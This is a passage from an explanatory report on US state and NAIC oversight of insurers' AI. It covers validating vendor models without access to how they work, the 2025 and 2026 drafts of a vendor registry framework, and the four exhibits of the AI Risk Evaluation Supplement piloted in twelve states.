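A national insurer that provides a tenth of a vendor's revenue can probably get an audit clause, but a small mutual insurer with 8,000 policies probably can't, and it may not employ anyone who could conduct the audit. Vendors also have reason to keep the workings of the models they sell secret, since a customer that learned how a model worked could build its own.

It is hard to tell how often this happens. Lindsey Klarkowski of NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, told the working group in August 2026 that members had not reported trouble getting information from vendors. That is hard to reconcile with McKenney's account unless insurers are content with less information than regulators want, which seems quite possible.

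One reply is that insurers should not rely on tools they cannot vouch for. This is legally hard to fault, because the rating law makes no exception for insurers whose vendors withhold information. In practice, it would most burden small insurers, which can't easily build a replacement and would have to price with cruder information than their larger competitors. So it matters how much an insurer can check without the vendor's help.

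An insurer can check quite a lot about a vendor's model without access to its workings, since neither validation method in guideline 3.4, expert review or comparison with later data, requires it. Suppose a vendor scores roofs from photographs but won't explain its method. The insurer can buy scores for 20,000 houses it has insured for the past three years, based on photographs taken before that period, and sort the houses into five equal groups by score. If roof claims averaged $150 a year per house in the best-scoring group and $330 in the worst, with a steady rise in between, the score predicts this insurer's losses. If the averages hardly differ, the insurer has no good basis for using the score to set premiums. Later photographs would distort the test, because a house that lost its roof in a storm and got a new one would score well despite its large claim.

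The insurer can also send inspectors to 200 of the houses and compare their findings with the scores. It can resubmit the same set of photographs every month to find out whether the vendor has changed the model without notice. The test for proxies that the Center for Economic Justice proposed in 2023 would also work, because it treats the score as one more factor in a formula and doesn't require access to the inside of the vendor's model. But the test needs data on race and other protected characteristics, which is again missing.

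Outside testing can show that a score predicts claims, but not whether the vendor built it from data that an insurer may not lawfully use, and it does little to explain to a homeowner why the roof scored badly. It can also miss rare errors. If the score is badly wrong for one house in a thousand, a random sample of 200 inspections has about an 82% chance of including none of those houses. An insurer with doubts could limit the score to a minor role, such as choosing which houses to inspect.

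### A proposal to regulate vendors directly

Within months of adopting the bulletin, the NAIC began to consider overseeing vendors directly. A new task force on third-party data and models first met in March 2024 to consider whether the existing rules were sufficient (Hamilton, 2024, *US NAIC Summer 2024 National Meeting Highlights*). It is now a working group, and its 2026 charges include proposing a framework for overseeing such data and models (NAIC, 2026, *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group*).

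Mary Block of Vermont said the project began because insurers and vendors had complained that the states lacked a uniform framework. Some vendors file their models as "advisory organizations", a category meant for bodies that supply many insurers with loss statistics and suggested rates. Doug Ommen of Iowa said these vendors don't really belong in that category, so he had to decide whether to revoke their registrations or find an alternative. Arizona has created a category for data and model vendors, and some other states let unlicensed companies submit filings for information only.

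The working group released its first draft, the NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), on December 9. Vendors would have to register before insurers could use their products in any function that directly affects consumers. A model vendor would document how it develops, tests and updates its models, and agree to show regulators its validation results, any bias tests and a log of changes. A senior officer would attest every year that the governance program was effective and complied with state insurance law. A state could also require a vendor to file a particular model for approval, for example because its methods were opaque or consumers had complained. This filing requirement is the most clearly "risk-based" part of the framework, since registration would apply to every vendor within its scope.

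The draft drew 23 comment letters. In the NAIC's *Framework Comments*, ACLI called a compulsory framework unnecessary because the bulletin already gave useful guidance on third parties, though ACLI had opposed much of that guidance in 2023, before it was softened. ACLI also argued that the framework lacked statutory authority and did not clearly identify the gap it was meant to fill. The point about authority seems right for most vendors. A department can restrict what an insurer uses, but it generally has no direct power over a company it doesn't license, and the NAIC cannot give it that power by adopting a framework.

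By March 2026 the group had agreed to start with a registry focused on governance and a consistent approach to pricing and underwriting, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). On July 8 it released a narrower draft, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026).

| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization review, marketing and fraud detection | Property and casualty pricing and underwriting |
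| Registration | Required before insurers may use the product | Voluntary, through an NAIC registry |
| Vendor's governance program | Regulators assess and approve it | Vendor submits it; no approval step |
| Who attests each year | A senior officer | A senior leader with relevant technical expertise |
| If a vendor withholds information | State may disallow the model | State may bar insurers from using the model or data |

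Under the July draft, a registered vendor's governance program would have to be consistent with the Model Bulletin. This would restore much of the contract term that the bulletin's drafters cut in October 2023, but regulators would ask for the program themselves instead of leaving that to insurers.

### Objections to the July draft

The group received 11 letters on the July draft. APCIA, which represents property and casualty insurers, called the draft a meaningful improvement but doubted that the registry would be voluntary in practice. A vendor can decline to register without facing the penalty, which applies only to withholding information a regulator has requested. But a vendor whose product affects rates can expect such requests either way, so staying off the registry may gain it little. Erica Eversman of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute asked in July why registration shouldn't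 be mandatory if it helps both regulators and insurers. Jason Lapham of Colorado, who chairs the group, had said that the incentive to register would probably come from the insurers that vendors contract with.

Voluntary registration may also weaken confidentiality. According to Carlton Fields' *Next Round of Testing*, a law firm's account of an earlier stage of the debate, regulators might have no examination authority over a vendor that registered by choice, so the protections that come with that authority might not apply. Under the July draft, the NAIC would share information that a vendor marks as confidential only with states that have the power to keep it confidential, and some states may need new statutes to gain that power. According to Carlton Fields' *Around the Track* (2026), Nevada's regulators would protect a model's mathematics and weighting, but they want consumers to be able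 to learn that an insurer used a vendor's model and what data about them went into it, so they can correct errors.

Vendors objected most to the attestation, which would require a senior leader to attest that the vendor's data and models comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them. Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI, a property analytics company that supports most of the draft, said a vendor doesn't control how an insurer applies a score. Laura Panesso of ISO Verisk, another vendor, made a similar point. They seem to be right, since an insurer could use the same roof score to offer a small discount or to refuse coverage, and a state might allow one and forbid the other. Wanchin Chou, a Connecticut regulator, replied that departments lack the staff to check everything and need vendors to take responsibility for what they build. Rehor proposed, as a compromise, that vendors attest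 to the product as they license it and insurers attest to how they use it.

The registry would not remove the insurer's difficulty under guideline 4.0. McKenney saw an advantage in letting vendors give regulators information without sharing it with insurers. But the July draft leaves insurers fully responsible and requires them to validate each model and secure contractual access to the "necessary information", without the earlier qualifier "where appropriate and available". APCIA asked the group to recognize the practical limits of what insurers can oversee. A regulator who has examined how a model works could at least tell an insurer to stop using it, but the draft doesn't assign anyone to evaluate what vendors submit. When a lawyer asked in July whether the NAIC would judge the quality of a vendor's governance or only check that the documents were there, Lapham said the group still had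 to work that out.

This first phase excludes claims, life insurance and health insurance, so the framework would not yet cover software that estimates car repairs or helps a health insurer decide whether a treatment is necessary. Lapham said later phases could cover other functions. He hoped to have a final text ready for the Fall National Meeting, where the group had an hour scheduled on November 16, 2026, but said in August that the timing would depend on the revisions.

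## What regulators may ask to see in an examination

A state insurance department learns about an insurer's AI mainly by asking the insurer. Section 4 of the bulletin lists what the department may ask for. Since 2025 the NAIC has been turning that list into a set of questionnaires, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement.

### How an inquiry starts and runs

An inquiry may begin with complaints or the department's own market analysis, or as part of an already planned examination. For example, if several drivers complain that an insurer's offers don't cover their repairs, the department may look into how the insurer calculates its offers. Regulators decide how far to go. Under the NAIC bulletin, they may question the insurer, read its documents or carry out a targeted examination, and they may hire outside specialists. The specialists probably matter most to small departments, which may not employ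 anyone who can evaluate a neural network.

Regulators may ask these questions even if an insurer has no AIS Program. They may also ask which AI systems a program leaves out, so an insurer can't limit the questions by narrowing its program. If the program covers underwriting and pricing but not the customer service chatbot, an examiner can still ask about the chatbot. A department may request anything else it considers relevant.

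### The documents on the list

The first items are the written program and proof that the insurer adopted and follows it. An insurer could buy a well-written program from a consultant and then ignore it, so regulators may also ask for training materials, internal audits and records of the committees that oversee AI. According to NAIC minutes, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators in August 2026 that a company should be able to produce an example of a person challenging or changing an AI system's result, or stopping the process. Such an example is probably better evidence than the text of the program.

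Regulators may next ask for the insurer's inventories. Guideline 3.3 of the bulletin calls only for an inventory of predictive models, but Section 4 also covers inventories of AI systems used to make or support decisions that could unlawfully harm consumers. An insurer that listed only its predictive models, as the guideline asks, could be missing an entry for a language model that an examiner asks about.

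Once an examiner selects a particular model, the requests become more detailed. The insurer should expect to show where the model's data came from, how it checked the data's quality, which thresholds it set, and whether it followed its own policies. Compliance with those policies is the easiest to check. If the policy calls for a test every quarter and the latest test is 14 months old, the examiner can find the problem without understanding the model. An insurer that promises monthly tests but runs them quarterly may look worse than one that promises only an annual test, so a cautious lawyer might advise an insurer to commit to less frequent testing.

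Regulators may also request records of validation and model drift. Imsirovic suggested looking at what the company did when a model drifted, such as adjusting a threshold, limiting the model's use or adding human review. He considered a dashboard weak evidence if it never led to any changes.

For vendors' systems and data, the list covers the insurer's due diligence, its contracts, its audits and any validation records. Examiners may read the contract terms on warranties, data sourcing, intellectual property, confidentiality and cooperation with regulators. An insurer whose vendor refused an audit will have little to show examiners beyond its own tests of the product.

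Guideline 2.2 advises insurers to develop their documentation requirements "with Section 4 in mind", so in practice they can use the list of what an examiner may request to decide which records to keep, although the bulletin does not prescribe specific documents.

### Four questionnaires

The list leaves each department to write its own questions. The NAIC's working group on big data and AI proposed a common set in the summer of 2025, under the name AI Systems Evaluation Tool. It was already discussing version 2.0 that November, according to minutes from the NAIC (2025), and changed the name in mid-2026. Version 5.0 of the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, from September 2026, has four exhibits:

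- Exhibit A counts the insurer's AI systems and models in 13 business areas, and requests an inventory.
- Exhibit B covers the AIS Program, either as a narrative or as a checklist.
- Exhibit C has 15 questions about each high-risk model.
- Exhibit D covers 25 types of data that a model might use.

Departments may use all, some or none of them. The NAIC's existing handbooks for examiners still govern which companies to question.

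### One claims model from A to D

Take the earlier example of the auto insurer, with its photo model that sends claim offers no employee reviews and a newer tool that summarizes documents for adjusters. The insurer might complete the claims row of Exhibit A like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI systems in use | 2 |
| AI systems introduced in the past 12 months | 1 |
| Models with direct consumer impact | 1 (other AI/ML) |
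| Models with material financial impact | 1 (other AI/ML) |
| Use cases | Estimate repair costs and send offers; summarize claim documents |

Both entries in the middle of the table refer to the photo model. It has a direct consumer impact because it automates a decision about a consumer. Whether it counts as having a financial impact depends on a dollar threshold, which either the regulator or the insurer sets. If the offers total $60 million a year, an average error of 10% would come to $6 million, above a $5 million threshold.

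The summary tool's model appears in neither count. A model has direct consumer impact only if it automates a decision or suggests one to a person, and the tool does neither. Leaving it out makes sense if adjusters read the original documents. If they don't, a summary that omits an injury could cost a claimant thousands of dollars, and a regulator would have to spot the tool in its entry under use cases.

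In the second part of Exhibit A, the regulator asks for the model inventory and the insurer's rating of each model's inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls. The insurer in this example sends claims above $3,000 to a person, but that is a control, so it shouldn't lower the photo model's inherent risk rating.

The regulator may stop here if the insurer uses little AI or only low-risk AI, or if its AI is unrelated to the subject of the examination. For example, an examiner looking into claims could stop if the insurer used AI only to choose where to advertise. The photo model is high-risk and handles claims, so this examiner would probably continue.

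In the checklist version of Exhibit B, the insurer cites the document and page where its program covers each of 16 subjects, such as consumer complaints, employee training and vendors' systems. It must explain any gaps in a separate column. In the narrative version, it would have to disclose that no human reviews the photo model's offers, describe how it finds and fixes errors, and state whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. Both versions carry a disclaimer that the questions create no new requirements. That is legally correct, but an insurer without a written program would still have to answer "no" to the first checklist question.

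For Exhibit C, the insurer gives the model's version, developer and limitations, and explains how it tests the output, when it last did so, and how it reviews the model for compliance with the law. It might explain that estimates are less reliable for new cars with sensors in their bumpers. The insurer sets the criteria for "high-risk", so it has some influence over which models Exhibit C covers. The inventory is a partial safeguard, since an examiner can see the models the insurer rated lower and ask about them.

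In Exhibit D, the insurer marks which of the listed data types it used to develop the model and states how the model uses them and whether they came from a vendor. The list includes aerial imagery, race, criminal convictions, social media and voice analysis. The photo model would have entries for image analysis and vehicle data. The repair prices that the insurer bought to train it could explain why the offers are too low, but no row clearly fits them. A regulator could add them in the last row, which is open for other data.

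After reading all four completed exhibits, the examiner would know a lot about how the insurer manages the model but not whether its offers were fair. Exhibit C calls for a discussion of testing, but none of the exhibits calls for figures on how consumers fared. To judge fairness, the examiner would still need to compare a sample of offers with the final repair bills. The Center for Economic Justice had criticized the bulletin on much the same grounds.

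### Risk to the insurer itself

The supplement also covers a risk that the bulletin hardly mentions, that AI could damage the insurer's own finances. Suppose a model estimates that an insurer needs $400 million to pay existing claims when it needs $460 million. No customer has been harmed yet, and the error may not violate any consumer protection law, but the company is $60 million weaker than its accounts show. If it fails, some of its policyholders' claims may go unpaid.

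Exhibit A has rows for investments, reserves and reinsurance. Exhibit B covers both the effect of AI on financial statements and the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment, an insurer's internal review of whether it has enough capital for its risks. Financial examiners can use these parts without opening a consumer protection inquiry.

Combining the two purposes can cause examiners to overlook harm to consumers. In version 5.0, the NAIC defined inherent risk as the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting, and removed the bulletin's definition of "Degree of Potential Harm to Consumers". Insurers should also consider materiality, the dollar threshold, when deciding which models are high-risk. If a model underpaid 500 customers by $2,000 each, the total would be $1 million, far below a $5 million threshold. The underpayment would still be serious for those customers, so a regulator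 concerned about them should probably set a separate threshold for consumer harm.

### Are generalized linear models machine learning?

A generalized linear model (GLM) is a statistical formula that insurers have long used to set prices. In a common version, each fact about the customer multiplies the expected cost:

expected cost = base × factor₁ × factor₂ × ...

If the base is $600, the factor for a young driver is 1.30 and the factor for a car kept in a garage is 0.90, a young driver who keeps the car in a garage has an expected cost of $600 × 1.30 × 0.90 = $702. The insurer estimates the factors from past claims.

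The bulletin defines machine learning as the ability of computers to learn from data "without being explicitly programmed". A GLM arguably qualifies because its factors come from the data, but that reading would also cover fitting a straight line to a few points, which few people would call AI.

One practical reason to leave GLMs out is that an actuary can read every factor in the formula, and regulators already see many pricing models in rate filings. Counting GLMs could also obscure the figures that regulators most want. An insurer with 60 GLMs and one chatbot would report 61 models, and regulators would learn little from that total about its use of newer technology.

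The main reason to include generalized linear models (GLMs) is that a simple formula can still discriminate unfairly. Zip code can stand in for race in a GLM just as it can in a neural network. In version 5.0, the NAIC classifies GLMs as a machine learning technique and warns that they too can cause unfair discrimination.

Exhibit A now has separate columns for GLMs, for generative and agentic AI, and for other models. The working group settled on this approach after hearing from a panel of actuarial organizations on July 22, 2026. In their summary of changes to the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, NAIC staff explained that a regulator could use the columns to see that a company relies on only one type of AI, and then limit further questions. In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described the change as a broadening of the pilot. That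 is a fair description of what insurers have to count, but the columns also make it easier for a regulator to set GLMs aside.

This compromise seems sensible. The label also matters less under the bulletin, which defines a Predictive Model as the use of "algorithms and/or machine learning" on historic data. A pricing GLM fits that definition with either label and belongs in the insurer's inventory.

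### The 2026 pilot

Twelve states began testing the questionnaires in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. California, Colorado and Florida had not issued the bulletin, but they could take part because a department's power to question insurers comes from statute.

Some states used the questionnaires in market conduct or financial examinations they had already planned. Others sent them as stand-alone inquiries, according to the NAIC's August minutes. Each state could change or add questions to suit the company, which must have made the answers harder to compare. Regulators from the 12 states met almost every week to share their experience. Nicole Crockett of Florida said this collaboration made the process effective.

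Regulators said little at the August meeting about the insurers' answers, though Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, mentioned that members of the group were getting different responses. The NAIC also surveyed the participating companies through September 30, using the first answers for version 5.0 and planning to use the rest for version 6.0. Some states expected to continue their pilots after that date.

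Apart from the treatment of GLMs and financial terms, most changes between versions 4.0 and 5.0 made the requests more explicit:

| Subject | Change in version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Model inventory | Regulators request it directly; earlier it was only implied |
| Exhibit A | Separate counts for consumer impact and financial impact |
| Exhibit B | Page references, and new questions on explainability and vendors' models |
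| Exhibit D | Insurer names the models that use the data |
| Definitions | New entries for agentic AI, AI models and direct consumer impact |

The staff summary also notes that pilot companies often received several exhibits at once because regulators were testing the whole document, and that insurers may get shorter requests in ordinary use.

### What insurers objected to

Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups were heavily criticizing the project before the pilot began. Ten insurance companies were then due to take part.

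In *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*, Hilton (2025) reports that Ommen described the tool as one more option for examiners and part of an effort to understand what companies were doing. The option is only the regulator's, though, and an insurer that receives the questions in an examination has to answer them as it would any other examiner's question.

Insurers that took part in the pilot could still be penalized. The NAIC's pilot plan (2026) states that the pilot "does not preclude" states from taking other regulatory action on AI. A department could hardly promise not to penalize insurers in a planned examination, since it can't ignore illegal claim denials just because it found them during a pilot. Leniency is easier to justify for a stand-alone questionnaire, where the regulator mainly wants candid answers. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a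 NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advises companies to treat a pilot request as if it were an early examination, because it may influence what examiners look at later. Version 5.0 supports this advice, as it instructs regulators to let the answers affect their examination plans.

ACLI, the life insurers' association, accepted that regulators need to understand how companies use AI. In its letter of December 2, 2025, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle, 2025), it asked for a tool that focused on outcomes, avoided unnecessary complexity and protected confidentiality.

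Version 5.0 eases the burden somewhat by letting an insurer offer its existing inventory in place of Exhibit A and refer to answers it has already given to any state. Regulators "may" accept earlier answers but don't have to, so an insurer that operates in all 12 pilot states may have to answer more than once. States can also run separate inquiries. Insurance Journal reported that California opened its own survey in November 2026, which covers some of the same topics, including governance and vendors.

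The supplement's confidentiality provision can't add any legal protection beyond what state law already provides. Regulators are to keep an insurer's answers confidential to the extent that their own state's law allows, and to cite the relevant statutes when they request the information. An insurer should therefore check which statute applies before it describes a model's weaknesses in Exhibit C, especially if the questionnaire arrives outside a formal examination.

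### Adoption and enforcement

The working group planned to take comments on version 5.0 for 30 days and on version 6.0 for 14 days, then consider version 7.0 for adoption at the Fall National Meeting in Dallas on November 14–17, 2026. Public reports available in early December do not show whether the NAIC adopted the supplement at that meeting, or which version. Nathan Houdek, the Wisconsin commissioner who chaired the group, left office on December 4, according to Insurance Journal's *Wisconsin Insurance Commissioner Houdek Stepping Down* (2026).

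Even if adopted, the supplement would not itself be a basis for penalties. If an examiner found that an insurer had systematically underpaid claims because of the photo model, the department would have to show that the insurer violated a statute, such as the state's unfair claims practices act. The bulletin and the questionnaires could help the department find the evidence, but its order might not mention them, so it is difficult to judge from public orders how much enforcement the bulletin has led to.

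Regulators may learn more than the public about actions taken against an insurer over its use of a model. In Exhibit C, they ask about any such action by any authority, including fines, informal agreements and voluntary compliance plans. The insurer has to answer only as far as the law permits, and its answer would normally stay confidential.
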